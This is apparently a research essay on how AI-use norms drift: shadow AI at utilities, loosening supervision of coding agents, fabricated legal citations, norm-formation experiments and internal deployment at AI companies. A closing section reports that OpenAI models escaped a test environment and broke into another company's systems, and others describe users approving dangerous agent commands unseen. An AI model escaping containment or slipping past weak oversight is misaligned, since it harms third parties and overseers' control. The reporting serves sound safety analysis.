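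### Unapproved tools at utilities and telecoms companies

The evidence that most resembles Vaughan's process comes from Australian critical infrastructure. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. Participants at 26 of the organisations described unapproved AI use as common, and the other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early.

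Some organisations tolerated unapproved tools until they could offer an official one. "We'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version," one participant said. But staff often kept using public tools alongside the official product after it arrived. Another participant said that people were already using ChatGPT when the policies came in and had continued to use it.

Risks also arose with approved software. Staff used approved tools on data they were allowed to see, but "in ways that hadn't been assessed or approved". In one case, AI analysis could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access control. Suppliers also turned on new AI features in products the organisations already had, sometimes before security teams had reviewed the features.

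Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft regulatory submissions to public tools. One organisation's monitoring software recorded more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Participants reported no serious harm, and several said this was one reason they had not acted more firmly. Some judged a leak mainly by whether it contained customer data, which would make a drawing of a water plant seem less sensitive than a mailing list.

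Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call this "risk normalisation", in which repeated minor breaches become routine because nothing visibly bad follows. NASA reasoned similarly, treating each safe return as evidence of safety. But the researchers interviewed each organisation at one point in time, so they could not observe a standard loosening. They also spoke mostly to senior people, who may not know what happens in daily work.

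The interviews also show signs of learning. Some organisations monitored public tools to find out what staff needed before buying a product. Others used leaks as material for staff training. Many avoided strict bans because they expected people to switch to their own phones, where nobody could see the problem or talk to them about it. This reasoning is sensible if the organisation acts on what it sees, but much less convincing if monitoring produces 1,300 alerts a month and nothing changes.

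The drift in AI use is harder to notice than NASA's was. NASA signed a document each time it accepted more damage, whereas expectations about AI changed without any explicit decision to accept the risk, according to Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues.

### How supervision of coding agents changes

Coding agents leave better records. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. On its own, this increase looks like a clear case of complacency.

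But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Whether the change is dangerous depends on how much protection the approvals gave, and they seem to have given little. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the program's requests for permission. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show how often users miss dangerous ones. To measure that, the company paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands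 early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the results to justify a new default that replaces most of the requests with an automated check. Still, neither fact easily explains the decline within a session. It is normalisation over hours, because each harmless request leads the user to expect that the next one will be harmless.

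Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. People seem to consider a decision carefully when it is infrequent and they can see its purpose. An experienced user who stops approving single commands but reads the plan and watches the result may be supervising better than a beginner who clicks "yes" two hundred times.

However, the interruptions do not prove that this happens. Anthropic found that the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many interruptions therefore steer the work and may have nothing to do with safety. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering, and people who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. The data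 do not show how many harmful actions either group missed.

Anthropic's researchers add that software is unusually easy to check, because people can run it, and that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance. Slower trust would be reassuring, but because legal work is harder to check, a lawyer who does come to trust an agent will have had much less feedback along the way.

### Invented citations in court

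Law has the best public record of AI errors outside software. Any lawyer who follows the news should have known of the danger since the 2023 fines over ChatGPT's made-up citations. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" the profession. But by May 2025, when he wrote this, a public database listed 116 such cases in 12 countries, 20 of them from that month.

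Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In Britain, a tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

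The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth quarter by late November, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more decisions, but incomplete counting probably doesn't explain three falls in a row.

The change may not mean that lawyers have learned, since Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The total also combines lawyers' cases with those of people representing themselves. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve the second group, who have no firm or professional customs to learn from. Vaquill counted only the US decisions that involved a lawyer and found 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by early October. The yearly number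 among lawyers was therefore still rising steeply, although the quarterly peak may have passed.

Court decisions also lag behind the filings they concern, and they include only errors that someone noticed. These limits matter more as the errors become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February 2026 opinion in which a federal appeals court observed that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law. In April another appeals court dealt with briefs in which every case was real but three quotations were invented. A clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the argument.

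Formal rules did little to prevent the early growth in AI-tainted court filings. Pfefferkorn noted in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite judges' standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a lawyer who filed nonexistent quotations even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When the error came to light, he filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

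Judges have become stricter, whereas the reviewers at NASA came to accept the damage, so the courts have not normalised deviance. In March 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each and wrote that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Judges also reward honesty to some extent. One court told a lawyer that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had accepted responsibility. In a Wyoming case the judge counted a lawyer's candour in his favour but still removed him from the case and fined him $3,000.

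Drift could still be happening inside firms, where judges cannot see it. A partner who signs a hundred AI-assisted briefs without trouble is in the same position as the employee with the unchecked drafts. As models improve, such runs of good luck will last longer.

### Records that would separate drift from learning

The critical-infrastructure interviews mostly suggest drift, the agent logs mostly suggest learning with some drift, and the court cases show a stable rule that many lawyers were slow to follow. None of the three sources gives the share of finished work that contains a serious error nobody caught. If e is the share of AI drafts with a serious error and k is the share of those errors that people catch, the missing number is e(1 − k).

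Suppose better models cut the share of drafts containing an error (e) from 5% to 1%, and staff relax so much that the share of errors they catch (k) falls from 90% to 40%. The rate of uncaught errors then rises from five in 1,000 drafts (0.05 × 0.1) to six in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.6). Staff would be correct to report that the tool makes one-fifth as many errors, but their finished work would be slightly worse. If they also produced three times as many drafts, the number of errors reaching clients would more than triple. But if k fell only to 80%, the rate would drop to two in 1,000, and checking less would have been a reasonable response to a better tool.

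Courts could measure citation errors without waiting for complaints by drawing a random sample of filings every quarter and checking every citation, including whether each case supports the point it is cited for. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker that could do part of the work. Courts would have to separate filings by lawyers from those by people representing themselves, and record how many filings were prepared using AI.

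For coding agents, the supplier could compare users with similar tasks at 50 and 750 sessions and count the harmful actions each group let through. Following the same people over time would be better, because it would remove the difference between those who stay and those who give up. If harmful actions per task fall along with approvals, the users have learned which actions to check.

Utilities would first need to write a dated note each time they decide to tolerate a tool, leave a new feature on, or close an alert without action. Vaughan could reconstruct nine years of O-ring decisions because NASA had written them down. An investigator trying to learn when a water company began to accept ChatGPT would currently find few records.

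## How fast norms settle and whether they can still be changed

The faster a habit settles, the less time an institution has to influence it. Evidence from older technologies suggests institutions have a few months. Tyre and Orlikowski (1994), in *Windows of Opportunity*, studied how three manufacturing and service organisations adapted new production technology. Users explored and modified it for a fairly short time after it arrived, then largely stopped as the work became routine. Problems they had not solved by then often became part of normal practice. Later changes came in bursts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered something new. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, a companion article for managers, adds that efforts to adapt the technology fell sharply after the first few months. People came to take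 for granted the technology and the habits and assumptions around it.

If this pattern holds, a team that starts by pasting AI text straight into its reports and plans to add checks later would seldom add them.

Orlikowski's 1996 study of customer support staff who logged calls in a shared database found something closer to continual change. Day-to-day changes in use may be easier with a database than with a production line, and they are easier still with a chatbot. The support staff could also read each other's entries, which regularly led to new discoveries. People who use a chatbot privately have as much flexibility as the support staff had, but they have no colleagues' entries to read.

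### Why early habits harden

Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha, in *Tightening the iron cage or path dependence in norm formation?*, built a simulation of a team in which members copy what they remember seeing colleagues do. It is a system-dynamics model, which tracks quantities that build up and drain away over time. Here the quantity is M, the number of relevant memories the team holds:

dM/dt = a × o × N − M/F − M/L

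N is the number of members, a is how many times a month each member engages in the behaviour, and o is how many colleagues notice each time. F is how long people remember and L is how long they stay, both in months. The norm is the average of the remembered behaviour, and people follow it more closely the more memories they hold.

The equation multiplies how often people act by how many colleagues notice each act, so no memories form if either is zero. In the standard run, ten people each act 25 times a month, three colleagues notice each act, memories last a month and members stay for 15 months. This produces about 70 memories per person. If only one colleague notices each act, the figure drops to about 23, and behaviour varies roughly three times as widely around the norm.

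Conformity then reinforces itself, because people who follow the norm closely give their colleagues more consistent examples to remember. With the standard numbers, a norm reaches about two-thirds of its full strength in one month and 96% in three. That speed comes almost entirely from the assumption that people forget within a month, which Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha chose rather than measured. The result agrees with Tyre and Orlikowski's figure of a few months, but it isn't independent evidence for it.

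The simulation is more useful for showing where norms end up. In 50 runs that differed only in their random numbers, the norm always settled quickly and then barely moved, but where it settled varied widely because of small accidents in the first weeks. In Barker's self-managing factory teams, the leadership's vision statement guided the teams' first weeks, which may be why they all became strict.

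Early chance events mattered less when something kept pushing members in one direction, and the norm drifted that way in nearly every run. For AI use, deadlines are the obvious constant pressure. A team that starts out checking every draft carefully could still end up skimming if it is slightly short of time each week.

Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha treated all members as equally influential, which they admit is usually false. A respected senior colleague who pastes in unread text during the first week probably has as much influence as several ordinary members.

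### Norms that outlive the people who started them

In 1961 the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell tested how long a group would keep a norm that made no sense, an experiment described in *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties* by Baum, Richerson and colleagues. People in a small group took turns reporting the size of a visual illusion. Most of the original members were stooges who exaggerated it, and the real participants went along. The experimenters then replaced the members one at a time, starting with the stooges. The exaggeration lasted for several replacements after the last stooge had left, then faded until people reported the illusion at its normal size.

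The exaggeration faded because every newcomer could look for themselves. A newcomer to a team that doesn't check AI drafts has no such evidence, because authors seldom hear about the errors that got through. That norm could therefore last much longer.

Baum and colleagues' own experiment with 278 students supports this reading. Groups of four chose between anagrams on red cards, worth 10 cents each, and on blue cards, worth 25 cents but followed by a compulsory wait. Every 12 minutes, a new person replaced the longest-serving member. An anagram took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait, blue paid about 6 cents a minute and red paid 10. All six groups strongly preferred red by the time they had replaced three members. With a one-minute wait, blue paid slightly more than red, at 12.5 cents a minute, and most groups wavered throughout. The groups formed a stable and sensible tradition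 when the difference in pay was large enough to notice.

Newcomers' existing beliefs also affect whether a norm lasts. In *The transmission of norms regarding group decision rules* (1997), confederates taught groups to choose between fictitious job applicants either by majority vote or by letting the most senior member decide. As the membership changed, the majority-vote groups kept their rule, and every seniority group switched to voting. Telling groups whether their decisions were right did not affect whether they kept their rule. A team might similarly abandon a ban on AI once it hires graduates who used chatbots throughout university, even if the ban had been preventing mistakes.

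Besides erasing old habits, turnover can make norms less stable and help better methods spread. In a simulation by Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha, cutting the average stay from 15 months to one made the norm drift more than twice as much. *Population turnover, behavioral conservatism, and rates of cultural evolution*, another simulation, found conditions under which newcomers who arrived knowing nothing helped a better method spread, because they were more inclined than established members to learn from others.

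A rule can also outlast its reason. In *Norms emerge through iterated learning*, participants read that purple berries were poisonous to certain imaginary creatures, and the story then passed along a chain of people. The original text described the danger without giving a rule, but norms emerged along the way. In much the same way, "the free version keeps what you type" could become "never put client names into AI", and staff might keep obeying that rule after their employer buys a version that protects the data.

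### Why similar offices end up different

Someone has to do a new thing first, and others join once enough people are doing it. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) called the number of people someone waits for their threshold. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

Suppose 100 staff are deciding whether to use AI for their reports, and each has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must already be using it before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 use it. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first user, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two. The average threshold would rise from 49.50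 to 49.51, and the number of users would fall from 100 to one.

Granovetter assumed that everyone can see everyone else. Suppose instead that some users keep quiet, so each has an even chance of being visible to colleagues. In the original office, the chain then stops at the first hidden user. On average only two people end up using AI, and the chance that at least ten do is one in 512.

That office is unusually fragile, so consider a sturdier one. Ten people would use AI whatever anyone else did, and the other 90 have thresholds from 1 to 90. If all use is visible, everyone joins. If colleagues can see only half of the users, the number of users n settles where

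n = 10 + n/2

which gives n = 20. Concealment has cut use by four-fifths without changing anybody's preferences. A manager who saw ten users in that office might conclude that there was little demand for AI, when simply making the existing use visible would bring in everyone.

Real thresholds probably bunch around some middle value, but this doesn't make outcomes steadier. Granovetter found that with a bell curve centred on 25, only about six people joined when the standard deviation was below roughly 12.2, while nearly everyone joined when it was just above that. He also imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds. About half of the crowds would end with one participant or none, simply because of who happened to be in them. Two departments that hire from the same pool could therefore have opposite habits with AI, and a researcher trying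 to explain why might find a difference in management or culture that had nothing to do with those habits.

Nobody has measured thresholds for AI use in this way. They would also vary with the behaviour, since the people in the grant-writing office had low thresholds for using a chatbot and high ones for saying that they used it.

### Overturning a settled convention

Replacing a convention is harder than starting one, because people lose something when they don't do what others do. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how many determined people it takes to replace one. The researchers put 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. After every group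 had settled on a name, which happened quickly, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one.

In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21% of the members, only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five where they made up 25% to 31%, most of the others switched. Two of the groups differed by only one confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with more.

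Centola and colleagues explain the sharp change with a simple model in which people remember roughly their last 12 rounds and use whichever name worked best in them. If a quarter of the group pushes the new name, a member meets it in three of 12 rounds on average and sticks with the old one. But sometimes a member will happen to meet it in seven or more, switch, and start spreading it too. The chance of this is about 1.4% when the minority is 25% of the group and about 0.07% when it is 15%. Above the tipping point, members switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

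The researchers say that 25% is not a universal figure. In their calculations, it rises as people's memories get longer, though it stays well below half. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites work in which the figure depends on how groups meet. The sample of ten groups was also small, although the line between failure and success was very clear.

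### Conventions among AI agents

Groups of language models can also settle on conventions, so AI agents working side by side in an office might adopt habits that no one chose. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one model play the naming game. In each round, two copies picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each copy remembered its last five rounds, and the instructions didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four models tested, all 24 copies were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round.

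The groups also had preferences that single copies lacked, so testing one copy at a time would have missed them. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, chose almost evenly between Q and M when it had no memories. By the third round it leaned towards M, because it reacted differently to mixed experiences depending on which letter was involved. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, so Centola's 25% figure does not carry over to machines.

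Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. In their *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked described the game as having a single partner. The best strategy in that game is to keep the first letter that works, and agents following it would have settled on different letters in different pairs. Memorisation also can't explain why small minorities overturned the outcome.

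The reply is persuasive about how the groups reached agreement, but agreement alone does not make a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers also have to measure what the agents expect of each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) adds that in such games the experimenter supplies both the environment and the goal. By contrast, nobody keeps score when an agent buys supplies for a firm, and the agent may have only a vague instruction to get a good deal while also trying to be helpful to the seller's agent.

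### What the toy tasks leave out

When a group chooses a letter or a name for a face, any option is as good as another, and everyone gains from agreeing. Rules about AI are different because they burden some people more than others. An employee who adopts a norm of careful checking gives up an hour per draft, mostly for someone else's benefit. A committed quarter of the group would probably have more trouble spreading that norm than a new name, and much less trouble spreading a shortcut.

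The players also found out immediately what their partner had done, which office workers often don't. A name can't be wrong, so none of these groups had to discover that their convention was causing harm. The players had no boss who could settle the convention with an instruction, and no reputation to lose.

Centola and colleagues calculated that if people were biased towards the old convention, the minority needed to change it would be only slightly larger. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes closer to the situation with AI, because its participants' preferences changed gradually while the old norm stayed in place, and they had to weigh the benefit of change against the pressure to conform. None of the experiments ran for months among people who would still be working together afterwards.

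### Whether new models reopen the question

Tyre and Orlikowski found that later bursts of change began with surprises and discoveries, and AI companies now release models that bring both several times a year. If each new model led people to reconsider how they use AI, no habit would have time to settle. Some evidence suggests this happens. Programmers at the marketing company Natural Intelligence grew more favorable to AI coding tools once the models improved, and employers dropped blanket bans on chatbots once protected versions went on sale.

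Both changes concerned what to use AI for, or whether to use it at all. There is also indirect evidence about how people treat the output, which suggests that trust carries over from one model to the next. Users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval more often as they gain experience. Those who have reached 750 sessions have probably been through at least one change of model, and they apparently did not go back to approving every step. That may have been reasonable if the newer models deserved more trust. Staff at some Australian utilities kept using ChatGPT after their employers had supplied an official tool. In the 1997 experiment, the groups that began with majority voting kept it even after hearing that their hiring decisions were wrong, so bad news alone does not always make a group reconsider a norm.

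A new model often arrives behind the same login and text box, so nothing prompts a team to stop and talk about how they use it. Distrust can also carry over from older models. Someone who stopped trusting chatbots after one invented a citation in 2023 may still be checking every detail of their output or avoiding them altogether.

New models probably lead people to reconsider which tasks they give to AI much more often than how carefully they check the results. People quickly notice a model's new abilities but seldom notice its new kinds of mistakes. An employer could test this by moving teams to a new model in random order and planting the same known errors in drafts before and after the switch. If the share of errors caught didn't change, people would have kept their checking habits without examining the new model.

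AI agents disrupt existing practice more than a better chatbot does, because an institution has to give agents accounts and permissions and decide who approves what. Making those decisions requires a discussion that a model update does not.

### When intervention is cheapest

A norm is easiest to change in the first weeks after a tool arrives, before colleagues have seen much of each other's use. Rahmandad and Vieira da Cunha's equation gives a rough estimate of how quickly it gets harder. Moving a norm halfway towards something different takes about as many new memories as the team already holds. With their standard numbers, that takes about 55 noticed acts after one week and about 225 after three months. The number hardly grows after that, so by this estimate a manager who has missed the first three months loses little by waiting to prepare properly.

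A habit of using AI gets harder to change over time because other things come to depend on it. For example, clients get used to faster turnaround, and a firm doesn't replace someone who left.

Acting early is also risky, because nobody yet knows what a good rule looks like. MemberOrg's 2023 guidelines were too vague to help its staff much. In the early weeks, examples are probably more useful than detailed rules. If a manager and a few respected colleagues do their AI work where others can watch, including the checking and the mistakes, the team's first memories of AI use will be of that. Most US workers still did not use AI daily by mid-2026, so many teams still have time to do this.

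A settled habit is easiest to change when something else has already disturbed it, such as a new kind of tool, a team merger, or an error everyone has heard about. At other times, Centola's result suggests recruiting a committed group of perhaps a quarter of the team before trying to persuade the rest, and keeping that group together until the change takes hold. Smaller groups in that study won a few converts, who then went back to the old way. The deadlines also have to change, or the constant pressure that produced the habit will bring it back.

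## How AI use is governed inside the companies that build it

AI companies have to decide how staff use agents before most other employers do. Their use of their own models for their own work is called internal deployment, and it often involves models that outsiders can't buy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that staff may use versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets, such as "helpful-only" models designed to comply with any request. The models may also be able to change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Since the companies use them to build their next models, a careless habit among a few hundred engineers could affect everyone who uses the products.

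The rules for this work could come from the companies' published safety frameworks, from internal procedures that outsiders rarely see, or from the engineers' own habits.

### What engineers hand over

The most detailed account of the habits is *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code in February and August that year.

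On average, respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. In the logs, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input rose from about 10 to about 20 per transcript in six months, while human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Yet more than half of the respondents said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

Anthropic's engineers gave reasons not to use AI for some tasks, unlike the staff at Amazon and Meta who chased places on leaderboards. They preferred to hand over work that was easy to check, that they found dull, or where quality was not critical. One sent throwaway research code straight to Claude but worked on conceptually difficult problems themselves. Another was less likely to use Claude the more exciting the task was.

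Most of these tests come down to time. Suppose a task takes t minutes to do by hand, s minutes to explain to Claude and c minutes to check afterwards. Handing it over saves time when

s + c < t

One engineer seldom used Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes, because explaining them would use up the time saved. Another knew a great deal about the team's code that Claude did not, which made s, the time needed to explain a task, large. When mistakes matter little, engineers can skip checking the work, so delegating saves time whenever s is less than t, the time they would take to do the task themselves. Many more tasks meet that condition. The preference for handing over dull work doesn't fit this pattern, since a dull task can still be important.

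Staff generally kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that needed "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. But many called the boundary a "moving target" and expected to redraw it as models improved. They seem to have been doing so already, since the share of logged transcripts that involved design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% in six months. One engineer compared the process to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute.

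The same growing trust could make checking harder. A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented junior colleague, and said only an experienced person would have recognised it as a problem. Several people worried that they would lose the skills needed to spot such problems if they stopped writing code. In the formula, better models reduce s, but an engineer who is out of practice needs a larger c to do the same check.

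It is unclear whether the engineers' tests are norms, because the study did not record whether colleagues would object if someone ignored them. The expectation that people ask Claude before asking a colleague looks like a norm. "Have you asked Claude?" had become a common response to questions, and an employee who enjoyed working with people disliked it. Another employee sent 80–90% of their questions to Claude. A senior engineer said junior colleagues came with questions less often, though they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the interviewees saw no change in how their teams worked together.

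The company does not seem to have designed these habits. In December 2025 it was still considering how to "establish best practices for AI-augmented work", four months after its engineers described their own.

The usage percentages are rough. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* began by asking for respondents' names, and it had them recall their AI use a year earlier in bands of 20 percentage points. Enthusiastic users may also have been more likely to reply. The logs are better evidence of the trend, but they show only how the mix of tasks changed, not how much work staff did.

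### Practice since the 2025 study

The study describes work with Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic has replaced several times, so its 59% figure is out of date. By August 2026 Claude wrote a large majority of the code merged into the company's production software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI wrote about 90% of internal code, as Kwon and Casper note, though he may have counted differently.

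Anthropic also has an unreleased model called Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that it is a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks and that Anthropic has no plans to release it.

Claude models now review code changes as well as write them. The blogger thezvi (2026) infers in *Anthropic Risk Report* that humans no longer do most internal code reviews. If that is right, engineers have handed over much of the checking they described as their own job in 2025.

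People may still make most of the decisions about what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of each instruction. But the study covered users in general rather than Anthropic's staff, who probably delegate more.

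Evidence from other AI companies is more limited. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kwon and Casper quote these goals, which show what management wants but not how staff work.

Staff impressions of AI also influence formal decisions. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 used a staff survey as evidence about the dangers of automating AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the survey's framing and its own earlier research on how poorly people estimate such things.

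### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company names dangerous capabilities and states what it will do if its models acquire them. Anthropic published the first version of its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Such frameworks mainly determine which tests and safeguards a model needs, and therefore whether staff or customers get the model at all. They have little to do with everyday decisions, such as whether an engineer reads the code Claude writes.

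Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it reported that it had fallen short of its own rules in a few ways during the first year. For example, it finished one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The company extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them.

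Five versions of the policy took effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, ending with version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The Next Web reports that the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says that its models may significantly help people trying to make such weapons but do not meet the new threshold.

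The company changed the policy itself as its models approached the limit, which sets this case apart from ordinary decoupling. Such a change can be sensible, because a threshold written before anyone had seen the models may measure the wrong thing. But thezvi argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen a rule when they are about to break it. He now takes such documents seriously but not literally, expecting companies to rewrite a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly and to treat a dangerous model as having crossed one even if it technically had not.

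The policy has also led to procedures that affect staff directly. Employees can report suspected violations, and since February 2026 they can also ask informally whether something might be one. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes the review that takes place before staff start using a new model. The company first allowed limited use of Model 2 in places with better controls. According to thezvi, this review is much shorter than the one before a public release. It consists mostly of discussions between key people and relies on tests of earlier versions of the model.

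### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. Three were already law, and the fourth was a bill in the US Senate.

| Rules | Do they cover models that only staff use? | What regulators learn about those models |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, once the company builds the model into a system for its own use | A high-level description of the company's safety process, and reports of serious incidents |
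| California's SB 53 | Yes, if staff use the model "extensively", which the law does not define | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and most incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined word, but only for models with a link to the state | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, most incidents within 72 hours, and a register of developers |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant models applies only to outside release | Code, training data and model weights on request, if officials know whom to ask |

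Kwon and Casper identify three gaps, one of which is uncertainty about scope. The EU AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. They think the exemption should not cover the use of AI to speed up commercial model development, but nobody had tested the boundary. In California and New York, a company could argue that its engineers were still trying out a model long after they had come to depend on it.

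Another gap is that the rules assume a product stays much the same between assessments. A model that only staff use can change every day as engineers retrain it or connect it to new tools, and the company itself decides which changes are big enough to disclose. Suppose it discloses any change that raises a capability score by 10%, and each working day's changes raise the score by 1%. After 60 working days the score is 82% higher (1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82), although no single day's changes came close to the 10% threshold. NASA's engineers made a similar mistake when they gradually accepted more damage to the space shuttle's O-rings.

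The remaining gap is a lack of information. Users, journalists and rival companies can notice problems in a released product, but only staff can notice them in an internal one. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025), a primer on internal deployment that Kwon and Casper cite, also drew attention to high-stakes use out of public view. Regulators need to know what a company is running before they can show that the rules apply, but they often cannot demand that information until the rules do apply. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans before testing on people.

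Kwon and Casper describe several possible remedies without choosing one. A law could apply whenever a model does work that the company relies on, reaches sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This would target the right cases but depend on companies' own reports. A limit on the total computing power staff use to run a model would be easier to verify, but it could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Legal protection for whistleblowers also matters, since staff may be the only people who see a violation. California protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, while New York's act has no equivalent.

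A related proposal from 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, divides the information companies should disclose into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. It weighs the benefits and risks of each disclosure, and companies could use it for public documents or for the confidential reports that the new laws require. The usage category comes closest to covering the de facto rules, but a company could fill it by describing its policy. Regulators would learn more from numbers, such as the share of AI-written code changes that a person reads before they take effect.

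### Whether OpenAI had promised to stop

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models …* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the incident required OpenAI to halt development under its own safety framework.

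OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two risk levels, High and Critical. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can attack well-defended systems in new ways without human guidance.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the unreleased model appeared to meet the definition. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading. But he noted that the definition refers to security flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had reached Critical. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

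A similar argument had taken place in February, after OpenAI rated its GPT-5.3-Codex model High for cybersecurity. Critics said the framework therefore required extra protections against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when staff used the model heavily. OpenAI replied that the protections applied only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability.

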